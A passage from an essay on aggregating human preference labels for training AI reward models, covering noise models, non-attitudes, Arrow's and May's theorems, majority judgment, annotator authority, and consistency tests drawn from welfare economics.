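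The 70 votes for A show when correction can succeed. In the third of the earlier populations, A won only because the 50 people with no preference chose the first option. Suppose the same 100 people answer many more questions, and the same 50 always click the first option. Their answers never depend on the question, so Dawid and Skene's method gives them no weight. If the other 50 are about equally reliable, B wins by 30 to 20. (The starting point matters here. The first option never loses a majority vote, so an algorithm that starts from majority answers would get stuck. One that starts from the vote shares would not.)

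Now suppose those 50 people have views on every question except this one, where they choose A because its name is familiar. Their other answers look ordinary, so the model gives their votes full weight and A wins by 70 to 30. The model would give the same result for the first population, in which 70 people really prefer A.

### Can a noise model include people with no preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models exist, with parameters for annotators and items, but they object that each kind of response needs its own treatment. They also argue that work in the tradition of Dawid and Skene assumes that annotators have preferences to recover. In addition, they argue that a standard noise model is worst at handling errors that lean towards permissiveness.

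The last objection is too strong. A confusion matrix is designed to handle errors biased in one direction, and it handles them well as long as the bias differs between annotators. The other two apply to many models in use, but not to all possible ones. Aczel and colleagues' model already includes a class of responses that do not reflect a preference, and it estimates the probability that each response belongs to that class. A developer could exclude the likely guesses and keep the rest, which is close to what Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for non-attitudes.

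What a model cannot do is estimate such a class from data that contain no trace of it. With one response per person to one question, there is still one equation for p, q and b. A small change of design can help. Suppose the developer shows A first to half the respondents and B first to the other half, and let f be the chance that someone with no preference picks whichever option comes first. If people with a preference ignore the order, then

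share for A when A is first = (1 − q)p + qf

share for A when B is first = (1 − q)p + q(1 − f)

In the third population, f = 1 and the two shares are 70% and 20%. They average 45%, so B wins once the order effect is balanced out. The gap between them equals q(2f − 1), and since f is at most 1, a gap of 50 points means that at least half the respondents have no preference. In the first population, both shares are 70%, so comparing the shares distinguishes two populations that no model could be used to distinguish from the original responses alone.

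The new design still cannot distinguish the first population from the second, where half the respondents choose at random, because both give 70% in either order. Telling them apart requires more information, such as a "no preference" option or a second answer from the same people. As *BayesPath* notes, Dawid and Skene's model already lets an annotator label the same item several times. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated ratings, which is partly why they worked with PRISM and PluriHarms. So the defenders of noise models are right that a model can represent these errors, but Ghafouri and colleagues are right that most existing data are not enough to estimate them.

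The two sides are also closer in practice than their exchange suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues propose training reward models with a reliability weight for each annotator, much as Huang and colleagues weight theirs. Ghafouri and colleagues base the weight on how consistently an annotator answers versions of the same question, while Huang and colleagues base it on how well the annotator matches an answer estimated from everyone's votes. An annotator with settled but unusual tastes would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. An annotator who always picks the longer reply would score well on both if most of the group did the same.

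## The case that a fair procedure needs no measurement

Election officials do not check whether voters hold stable preferences before declaring a winner. A vote from someone who picked a name at random counts as much as one from someone who read both manifestos. Some defenders of aggregation think other votes can work the same way. In their view, voters exercise a share of authority, and the result deserves respect because the procedure was fair, whatever the voters were thinking. If that is right, developers don't need to estimate how many of their annotators lacked a preference.

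### What Arrow's theorem requires

Social choice theory seems to support this view, because its theorems apply to rankings of any origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists votes, preferences, judgments and welfare as possible inputs. The best-known theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow proposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

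- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the only individual rankings that affect how the group ranks A and B are those of A against B.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is nobody whose strict rankings the group always follows.

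Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Borda's rule never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour example, whether red or blue leads depends on where people rank green.

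The proof uses only the form of the rankings, so it holds equally for people who rank by preference, by coin toss or in alphabetical order. But the responses must form rankings, and random answers to pairwise questions often don't. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time with three options and 62.5% of the time with four. An interface that asks for a complete ranking, as OpenAI's did, hides such inconsistency because any order a person submits is a ranking.

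### When the reason for an axiom lapses

Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", so each needs a reason, and the usual reasons assume the responses are preferences. Arrow thought nobody could dispute weak Pareto without adopting "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Suppose 100 people with no view about A and B all pick A because it comes first on the list. Weak Pareto requires the group to rank A above B. But if B had come first, all 100 would have picked B, and choosing B now would deny nobody anything they want. Their unanimity therefore gives no welfare reason to choose A. They might have another reason to accept A, such as a promise to abide by the count, but a promise to abide by a coin toss would bind them equally.

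The reason for requiring non-dictatorship can also fail to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that includes Zelig, who has no preferences and copies whoever sits closest. Zelig and that neighbour always form a majority, so the group always ranks the options as Zelig does, which makes Zelig a dictator by Arrow's definition. But Zelig is only copying, and the extra power belongs to whoever sits closest.

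The independence condition applies only to the aggregation rule. Majority voting satisfies it, but adding a third reply can still reverse the result between the first two if seeing it changes how annotators compare them.

### May's theorem and equal authority

Arrow's result is negative, but a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 gives proceduralists something to build on. It covers choices between two options, where each person votes for A, votes for B or abstains. May set four conditions:

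- *Decisiveness:* every set of votes leads to a win for A, a win for B or a tie.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- *Neutrality:* if everyone switched their vote between A and B, the result would switch too.
- *Positive responsiveness:* if A is winning or tied and one person changes their vote in A's favour, A wins.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose ten people vote for A, ten vote for B and five abstain. If all the voters switch sides, each option still has ten votes, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. By neutrality the result must also reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. If one abstainer now votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further votes for A keep it ahead. The same argument works for any number of votes and for B.

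Each of these conditions can be defended as a form of fairness, and none refers to a mental state. Anonymity gives everyone the same power, neutrality treats both options equally, and positive responsiveness lets a single vote break a tie. Someone who votes for A on a whim has the same power as everyone else.

This is also an objection to the remedies that measurement theorists and statisticians propose. A developer who excludes inconsistent annotators, or gives more weight to those who seem accurate, violates anonymity. That may be harmless when the annotators are estimating a date, but it is harder to defend when they are deciding how an assistant should treat a political dispute, because the developer is then deciding whose opinions count. American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, which is one reason to distrust officials who judge whether voters are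 competent.

Neutrality, though, applies to the rule that counts the votes, not to the design of the ballot. If 100 people all choose whichever option is listed first, majority rule still treats A and B alike, but the procedure as a whole favours the option the developer put first. If the developer balanced the order, the votes would split 50 to 50, and a coin toss could break the tie. This fix suits the procedural view because nobody has to find out what the voters prefer. But it works only for features of the ballot, and can't help if people with no preference pick the longer reply.

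### The missing option to abstain

May's voters can abstain, but annotators often cannot. In the third population from the earlier example, B would win by 30 to 20 if the 50 people with no preference abstained. Since they have to choose, A wins by 70 to 30.

May's theorem still holds when everyone must vote, so majority rule remains the only rule that meets its conditions. But forcing people to answer gives them power they might have declined and takes influence away from those who care about the result. It also weakens the claim that the vote expresses their authority, since part of having authority over a question is being able to leave it to others.

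A proceduralist does not need to separate abstainers who are indifferent from those who have no view, because both have chosen not to influence the result. But Althaus found that poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often in surveys, so adding an option to abstain may lead some groups to lose influence even when they do have preferences.

### Interests and judgements

Whether one vote each is fair also depends on what people are voting about. In a 1977 paper, Amartya Sen distinguished two tasks that social choice theorists had handled with the same framework. One is aggregating interests, where each person's ranking shows what would be better for that person and the group looks for a fair compromise. The other is aggregating judgements, where each person's ranking gives their view of what would be best overall.

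Sen argued that Arrow's framework is inadequate for aggregating interests, because rankings leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a proposal would transfer some money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their rankings would be the same, but the transfer would take from the poor to give to the rich. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike.

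Annotation raises the same problem. Suppose 70 annotators slightly prefer replies laid out as tables, while 30 others use screen readers that garble tables. If they vote for their own interests, a count of 70 to 30 leaves out how much more the minority has at stake. If they instead judge which layout would serve all users best, some of the 70 may vote against tables, and counting everyone's vote equally is easier to defend.

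Sen's distinction also affects which responses count as defective. A judgement formed on the spot can be sound, as when someone works out 17 × 24, but interests usually exist before anyone asks about them. A screen-reader user who clicks at random still has a strong interest in the layout, which the vote count doesn't reflect.

### Whether voting results mean anything

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that votes cannot reveal a popular will, even when every voter has a clear ranking. Reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, as Borda and Copeland do in the colour example, and the votes don't show which rule is right. Politicians can also change results by controlling the agenda or voting strategically, and observers usually can't tell whether they have done so. Econlib quotes Riker's conclusion that this leaves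 all outcomes of voting "meaningless and uninterpretable".

Both arguments are much weaker when there are only two options, because only majority rule then satisfies May's conditions, and nobody gains by voting against their favourite. But someone still has to choose the two options, and in annotation that is usually the developer.

Riker's argument about manipulation resembles the worry about non-attitudes, since in both cases some results reflect people's preferences, others do not, and an observer can't tell which. This doesn't make every result meaningless. The results that reflect preferences are still meaningful, though people have good reason to hesitate before relying on any particular one. Riker's critics have also disputed how often manipulation succeeds. *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds Gerry Mackie's book *Democracy Defended* powerful against the empirical claims that Riker's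 followers repeat, but less convincing on why the theory might be wrong.

Riker defended elections because citizens can use them to remove officials, which does not require a popular will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that this defence also needs votes to be meaningful. If results were arbitrary, voters would remove good officials as readily as bad ones. Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that the possibility of cycles does not show that actual results are arbitrary, and that voting can be defended as a fair procedure or as fallible evidence of the right answer.

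Their point about officials is a problem for any purely procedural defence. As the philosopher David Estlund has stressed, a coin toss also treats all people and all options equally. Majority rule differs because it responds to votes, but that is an advantage only if the votes are related to what people want or believe. If all 100 voters answer at random, majority rule is no better than a coin toss.

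The procedural view therefore needs some facts about voters, but much weaker ones than a measurement theorist would ask for. Even if nine voters in ten answer at random, option A's chance of winning goes up when some of the others switch to it. A proceduralist can call the vote responsive enough without knowing how many people answered at random, as long as the ballot favours neither option.

### Grades in a shared language

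Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a method in which voters grade each option with words such as "Excellent", "Good" and "Poor" instead of ranking the options. The option with the highest median grade wins. If medians are equal, one copy of the shared median grade is repeatedly removed from each tied option until the medians differ. Grades contain more information than rankings, so this offers a way around Arrow's theorem. If people grade each option against a fixed standard, adding a third option does not change the grades of the first two.

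Medians also limit the damage an erratic voter can do. If four others scored the greeting that the annotator scored 10, 50 and 100, and gave it 60, 62, 65 and 70, the mean would range from 53 to 71 depending on which of the annotator's three scores was counted. The median would range only from 62 to 65.

However, the voters must all mean the same thing by each grade. In the following example, two of three annotators prefer A throughout, and the only change is that annotator 2 starts using harsher grades to express the same opinions.

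| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shared language | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| B, shared language | Fair | Fair | Excellent | Fair |
| A, annotator 2 harsher | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| B, annotator 2 harsher | Fair | Bad | Excellent | Fair |

A wins when the language is shared and B wins when it isn't, but a simple majority vote would choose A in both cases because it ignores how strongly people word their opinions.

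Balinski and Laraki tested their method in an exit poll during the 2007 French presidential election. They later showed the results to people who knew French politics, with the candidates' names hidden. These people could identify the four leading candidates from the grades. The grades therefore carried information about the candidates, but the test doesn't show that different voters used the words in the same way. Two groups could mean different things by "Good" and still produce a recognisable pattern for each candidate.

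Majority judgment requires measurement invariance, which fails when annotators understand "helpful" differently. Judges at a wine competition can train together until they use the grades in the same way. Annotators could do the same, but a developer would need evidence that the training had worked. Majority judgment therefore depends on measurement more than an ordinary vote does.

### Do annotators have any authority to exercise?

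The analogy with elections also requires annotators to have some standing to decide. Coyne argues that nobody gains authority over an AI system simply by becoming an annotator. A group of annotators could gain it if the developer selected them at random or as a representative sample of the public, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. They would then be a "mini-legislature", whose choices would give the developer a reason to act even when it disagreed.

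Some differences between annotators and voters matter less than they first seem to. Annotators are paid, but so are legislators. Annotators may never use the system they help to train, but jurors are not bound by their own verdicts either. Coyne also considers the objection that annotators answer to the developers who hire them, and replies that governments keep their distance from the independent agencies they create.

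Actual annotation often fails Coyne's conditions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne notes that they screened prospective annotators for agreement with the researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgements to new cases. But a legislature whose members had to agree with the government before taking their seats would have no independent authority. Coyne warns that a developer who keeps control while presenting annotators as representatives or independent experts can seem to pass on responsibility for harm, even though that responsibility still lies largely with the developer.

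Annotators may also not know that they are deciding anything. Coyne compares the instruction "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which asks for evidence about other people, with "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", which asks for a decision. An annotator who sees only "Which reply is more helpful?" could reasonably take it as either, or as a question about what the company wants.

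Coyne observes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues, because they have other chances to be on the winning side. Here the result binds the system's users, and the views of those whose dialect or religion is rare among annotators may lose every time.

Coyne thinks only some questions call for this kind of authority. Developers may choose an assistant's tone themselves, because it is their product. But Coyne would let representative annotators decide on political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues would expect many annotators to have no stable preference on these questions. A proceduralist can accept this lack of stable preferences, provided the annotators are representative, know what they are deciding and can abstain.

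### Whose majority does a reward model follow?

A developer who meets all these conditions still needs a reward model that follows the majority, and a standard one may not, because it ranks replies by Borda score. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which a standard model does follow the majority. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of replies, which they consider realistic because a second label would double the cost. The recorded share preferring either reply is therefore 0 or 1. They prove that the fitted scores then put a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduce all the pairwise majorities whenever those form a ranking.

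With one annotator per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three to two among five people. If one of the five, drawn at random, judges each pair, red always beats green, because everyone agrees on that, while blue beats each of the other two with probability 0.6.

| Recorded result | Probability | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
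| Red beats blue and green | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie |

Whenever the recorded labels form a ranking, the fitted model reproduces it, as the theorem guarantees. But the colour that most of the five people favour in every contest comes first only 36% of the time, less often than red.

If a single annotator ranks all the replies to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did, the best fit for that prompt is that annotator's ranking. In Arrow's terms, the annotator is a dictator for the prompt. Xiao and colleagues rely little on this arrangement and call the consistency it produces "largely incidental".

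Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair train on the majority label, which yields Copeland's rule. If every annotator ranks all the replies, this satisfies both majority conditions and weak Pareto, and it puts a reply first whenever more than half of the annotators do. For a proceduralist, this design is better because every annotator has an equal vote on every pair. This design costs far more, and it still assumes that the model can give each reply any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when scores must be a linear function of the model's parameters, standard training can contradict pairwise majorities even if every pair receives the same number of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues note that such models can even violate unanimity.

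Proportional rules can also be fair. When three voters choose one reply and two choose another, Xiao and colleagues think it more balanced for a model to give the replies 60% and 40% of the time than to ignore the minority. But non-attitudes distort proportional rules more than majority rule. If half the respondents answer at random and the rest favour A over B by nine to one, majority rule still selects A. A proportional model would give B 30% of the time, although only 10% of people with a preference want it.

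Finally, an election settles a choice between the options on the ballot, whereas a reward model also scores replies that nobody has voted on. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that differences between the two settings may change how the classic theorems apply, and this difference matters a great deal for the procedural defence. Halpern and colleagues describe three extrapolations: from judged replies to new ones, from the developers' prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. A fair vote can give a developer reason to respect the result on the replies that people compared. For all other replies, the score predicts how people would have voted, and the developer needs evidence that the prediction is accurate.

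## The case for counting only answers that survive a change of question

Welfare economists, who study what makes people better off, handle doubtful responses by changing a feature of the question that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, and relying on the responses that stay the same. This test is stricter than the procedural view, since a vote that depends on the order may not count, but less demanding than measurement theory, which requires showing what the respondent was thinking.

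### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish a person's options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf should ignore. Examples are the order of the options, which one is the default, or a number the person happened to see beforehand. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

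Suppose an annotator compares replies A, B and C, in pairs and all together, in every possible order. The annotator chooses A whenever it is available, and otherwise chooses whichever of B and C comes first. Then A P* B and A P* C, but B and C remain unranked. A developer could train a model to favour A, but would have no basis for favouring either B or C over the other. Bernheim and Rangel advise economists to respect people's choices where those choices agree and "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

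P* has no cycles. If A P* B, B P* C and C P* A all held, a person offered all three could not choose B (because A is available), C (because B is) or A (because C is), and would have nothing left to choose. Also, if a person would choose an option from a list under some condition, P* ranks nothing else on that list above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

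Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide welfare judgements "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", so they don't need to treat choices as evidence of what a person wants. A preference that forms while the person answers therefore isn't a special problem, as long as the person would make the same choice under all the conditions.

Someone still has to decide which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if another person made the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the car. The time of the choice concerns the chooser, so it is ancillary. By this test, a reply's position on the annotator's screen is ancillary but its length is not, because the user gets the same long reply whoever chose it. A taste for long replies would therefore count, and a developer who regards it as a bias would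 need another reason to discount it. Bernheim and Rangel do let economists exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but they want explicit criteria for doing so.

### Finding consistent choosers from one answer each

To apply P*, a developer has to see the same person choose under several conditions, and most datasets contain only one answer per person to each question. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about consistent choosers as a group without repeated answers. They call a feature that should not matter a frame. For two replies that can appear in either order, their assumptions are:

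- *Frame separability:* the order does not change which reply a person prefers.
- *Frame exogeneity:* the order a person sees is unrelated to how they would answer, as when the developer assigns it at random.
- *Consistency principle:* a person who would choose the same reply in either order prefers that reply.
- *Frame monotonicity:* putting A first never makes anyone switch from A to B.

Suppose 80% of people choose A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. Under monotonicity, everyone who chooses A in second place would also choose it in first place, so 50% choose A either way. Everyone who chooses B when A comes first would also choose B if B came first, so 20% choose B either way. The other 30% follow the order. Therefore

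A's share among consistent choosers = 50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

Nobody can tell whether a particular person who chose the first reply was following the order in which the replies appeared. But people who chose the second reply were not, so the developer can treat them as a representative sample of consistent choosers.

If the developer showed each order to half the respondents and counted the votes, A would get 65%. The order followers would split evenly and pull the total towards a tie, as random answers do. Goldin and Reck point out that this could change the result of a referendum that requires a supermajority. With a two-thirds threshold, A would fail at 65% and pass at 71%.

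If monotonicity fails, the estimate is too close to an even split, as Goldin and Reck prove, so the true share here is at least 71%. Suppose, for example, that 10% of people always choose whichever reply comes second. The totals stay the same only if 40% choose A in either order, 10% choose B in either order, and 40% choose whichever comes first. A's share among consistent choosers is then 80%.

The method can miss random answers entirely. If half the respondents choose at random and the rest favour A by nine to one, A gets 70% in either order, so the method would classify everyone as consistent and estimate support for A at 70% instead of 90%.

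### What the order followers want

Counting only consistent choosers leaves out 30% of the people in the main example. If each of them has a preference, between 50% and 80% of the whole group prefer A, depending on how many of the order followers do. Without monotonicity, the range widens to between 30% and 100%. It is 30% if 30% choose A in either order, nobody chooses B in either order, and the other 70% all prefer B but let the order decide. Most people could therefore prefer B even though A gets at least half the vote in either order.

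Narrowing the range requires an assumption about why people follow the order. If order followers have the same preferences as everyone else, 71% of the group prefer A. But people may be less likely to follow the order when they care more about the result. If A's supporters care a lot and B's supporters hardly at all, B's supporters will be more likely to follow the order, and 71% will be too high.

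Goldin and Reck faced this problem in data on pension enrolment at a large American company. When new employees had to opt in, 49% enrolled. When the company enrolled them automatically, 86% stayed in. So 49% would enrol either way and 14% would stay out either way. Among these consistent employees, 78% preferred to enrol. The figure for all employees depends on what the 37% who followed the default prefer.

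| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they followed it because they had less at stake | 56% | 69% |

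Groups with more consistent employees were also keener to enrol, so the figure of 78% probably overstates support in the whole company.

A developer could collect better evidence by varying how easily annotators can resist the effect of order. Goldin and Reck suggest changing the time pressure, or asking some people to memorise a long number before they choose. Suppose that annotators who get more time choose A 72% of the time when it comes first and 54% when it comes second. The share who choose A in either order rises from 50% to 54%, and the share who choose B in either order rises from 20% to 28%. Only a third of the 12% who became consistent prefer A. That would suggest that order followers lean towards B, provided the extra time only helped people act on preferences they already had. If it let them form a preference, the result is poor evidence of what the hurried annotators wanted.

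A developer might instead decide that order followers have no preference worth counting. Goldin and Reck accept that the analysis could then cover only the consistent choosers. But if consistency correlates with particular opinions, removing inconsistent people gives those opinions more weight. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the harm ratings became stricter, and the ratings alone can't show whether the filter removed noise or people with lenient views. The developer could reweight the remaining votes so that each age group or nationality keeps its original share, but this corrects only for characteristics the developer has recorded.

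### Four tests for annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same idea to individual annotators, with four tests of consistency.

| Test | What the developer does | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the same item later | A non-attitude |
| Framing | Rewords the item without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the replies | Carelessness, such as settling for the first acceptable reply |
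| Related items | Asks several questions about the same value | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of repeated items on which they give the same answer. If ratings are out of 100, answers within about 15 points of each other can count as the same. The score for related items is the correlation between the annotator's answers to them.

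The framing test depends on the developer's judgement that two wordings mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but reject a pair in which one question is about accuracy and the other is about accuracy and completeness. They also treat asking how harmful a prompt is as equivalent to asking how dangerous it is. That seems more doubtful, because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so an annotator who rates it differently on the two questions may be consistent.

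Their cheapest scheme repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. It adds 5–10% to the cost. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Also testing reworded versions of 10–15% of the items brings the estimated extra cost to 15–25%. A full study brings it to 50% or more. It also repeats 20–30% of the items after a week or two, randomises their order, compares groups of annotators, and interviews 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria.

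The cheap scheme can identify people who click at random, but it is less suited to ranking careful annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator. With 20 repeated items, an annotator who gives the same answer 85% of the time in the long run gets a score with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Biases that survive the tests

Repeating a question works best against answers that resemble fair coin tosses. Suppose that people with a preference always repeat their answer, and that people without one choose A with probability b each time, independently. The second group gives two different answers with probability 2b(1 − b), so across all respondents

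retest agreement = 1 − 2qb(1 − b)

If half the respondents have no preference, agreement is 75% when b = 0.5, 91% when b = 0.9 and 100% when b = 1. The more strongly their answers lean towards A, the more they distort the vote and the less a retest reveals. (A third answer would help if everyone without a preference had the same b. People who answered A twice and B once would then outnumber people who did the reverse by b to 1 − b, which gives an estimate of b and then of q. Someone who always answers A would still look like a person who prefers it.)

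The table applies the time and order tests to the 70 votes out of 100. Each percentage is the share of respondents who give the same answer twice.

| How the 70 votes for A arose | Same question again | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B | 100% | 100% |
| 45 prefer A, 5 prefer B and 50 choose at random | 75% | 75% |
| 20 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 50 choose whichever comes first | 100% | 50% |
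| 20 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 50 choose A for its familiar name | 100% | 100% |

Neither test distinguishes people who choose A for its familiar name from people who prefer it. The developer would have to hide the names to tell them apart.

A test reveals a bias only if it changes whatever causes the bias, so the developer has to suspect the cause in advance. Goldin and Reck's method has the same limit. In one of their examples, people choose between a small sum now and a larger sum later, and the researcher varies which is the default. A person who gives in to impatience takes the small sum under both defaults, and the method treats that choice as a preference even if the person would be better off waiting by their own long-term standards.

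Some causes of an answer are hard to change without also changing the options. A developer who suspects that annotators favour long replies could ask them to judge shortened versions, but a shortened reply may lack something the annotators wanted.

### When annotators read "helpful" differently

Differences in what annotators take a word to mean also survive these tests. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do with the body. Reply A explains burial and cremation, and reply B offers sympathy and suggests calling a vet. Of 100 annotators who judge which reply is more helpful, 80 take "helpful" to mean "informative", and 68 of them choose A. The other 20 take it to mean "supportive", and 2 of them choose A. A therefore wins with 70 votes. If the developer had happened to recruit equal numbers with each reading, A would have lost with about 47.5% of the vote.

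Psychometricians check for such differences by testing measurement invariance. For ratings, a simple model is

rating = s + w × helpfulness + random error

The question is invariant if s and w are the same in every group. If only s differs, one group is harsher than another, but each group still ranks the replies correctly on average. Pairwise choices remove this difference, because a harsh annotator is harsh on both replies. If w differs, the same improvement in helpfulness raises one group's ratings more than another's. If the groups judge different attributes, no single scale of helpfulness fits them all.

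Researchers can also check individual questions for differential item functioning. A question shows this if people in different groups who are alike on the construct being measured, usually judged by their other answers, have different chances of giving a particular response. Suppose nurses and engineers judge ten pairs of replies. In eight pairs, one reply is both more informative and more supportive, and about 90% of each group choose it. In the other two, the more informative reply is less supportive, and 85% of the engineers but only 10% of the nurses choose it. Since the groups agree on the other eight pairs, general carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap.

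The gap does not prove that the two groups read the question differently, because nurses and engineers might both take "helpful" to mean "good for the user" and disagree about what a grieving person needs. To distinguish different readings of the question from disagreement about the answer, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators in interviews how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest replacing abstract words with more specific ones, so a developer might ask separately which reply is more informative and which is more supportive.

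Comparing nurses with engineers will also miss readings that vary within each profession. Cultural consensus theory's test for a single answer key can help, because researchers can use it to look for clusters of agreement without defining the groups first.

### Is there a preference beneath the frame?

Goldin and Reck assume that even people who follow the order prefer one option. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt assumptions of this kind in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning "preference purification". In their view, such attempts rest on a picture of each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

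One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why owning the mug for a few minutes should more than double its value. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the students had any valuation independent of the two situations.

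Infante and colleagues also discuss a cafeteria where customers choose more of whatever is prominently displayed. They imagine giving an ordinary customer, Joe, perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control but changing nothing else about him, and ask whether the position of the cream cake would stop affecting his choice. It might not, since seeing a cake can make someone want it, and wanting a cake is not an error of reasoning. In that case, removing every error would still not reveal a preference independent of the display.

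They accept that some choices are mistakes, as when people pay more than necessary for identical electricity. An annotator who prefers a reply because of a false date makes a similar mistake, since an objective standard can correct it. No obvious standard determines whether a reply should be warm or brisk.

If Infante and colleagues are right about the order followers in the main example, it is misleading to say that between 50% and 80% of people prefer A. Instead, 50% prefer A, 20% prefer B and 30% prefer neither. This would not change A's 71% share among consistent choosers, which doesn't depend on what the others want, or P*, which ranks options by choices alone. But Infante and colleagues call P* "rather unhelpful" when choices conflict, and they regard leaving out choices made with impaired reasoning as another way of purifying preferences.

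The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed preference purification, replied to the critique in *On the Econ within* (2016). He questions three separate claims: that psychology provides no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences.

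Someone who rejects the first claim may still have to accept the second. Even if every order follower has a preference, the votes in the main example are compatible with all of them preferring A or all of them preferring B. Purification would not determine the answer even if its defenders dropped the inner agent and aimed only to make a person's judgements consistent with one another, because a student could consistently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or any price in between.

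### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers can also make annotators more consistent by training them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested ways to bring people's choices closer to the formula that a learning algorithm assumes. People compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. One formula, partial return, adds up the points in the clip. Another, regret, measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

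The two formulas can rank the same clips differently. Suppose the goal is six moves away and each clip shows three moves. In one clip the vehicle picks up a coin but ends seven moves from the goal. In the other it heads straight for the goal and ends three moves away. The coin clip earns −2 points and the direct clip −3, so the coin clip has the higher partial return. But the direct clip has the lower regret. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44, which the vehicle can still achieve after the direct clip, while after the coin clip it can achieve at most −2 + 43 = 41.

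Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some people the quantities that a formula uses, trained others to apply the formula, and only reworded the question for a third group. Showing the quantities and training both brought choices close to whichever formula the researchers had chosen, but rewording had significant effects only for some formulas and settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training in a new domain, and the training no longer worked for one formula, possibly because the task was too tiring.

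Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods leave people's underlying reward function unchanged and affect only how people use it to choose. That is plausible in the game, because the points are fixed. Which clip earned more points and which shows better decisions are separate questions, each with a right answer. The training improves the measurement by making clear which question to answer.

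When annotators judge sympathy or political balance, there are no fixed points to hold constant. A developer could train them to favour replies that decline to take sides, and they might then give the same answers in every order and wording. Their consistency would show that the training had worked, but not that they had preferred such replies beforehand. The developer could look for effects outside the task, for example by letting the annotators choose an assistant for their own use. If they still chose one that takes sides, the training would have changed their answers but not what they want, whereas if they now chose a neutral one, it might have created the preference. Slovic, who wanted survey designers to help people construct their preferences, might accept one created this way if the training had helped the annotators think the question through, but not if it had only taught them a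 rule.

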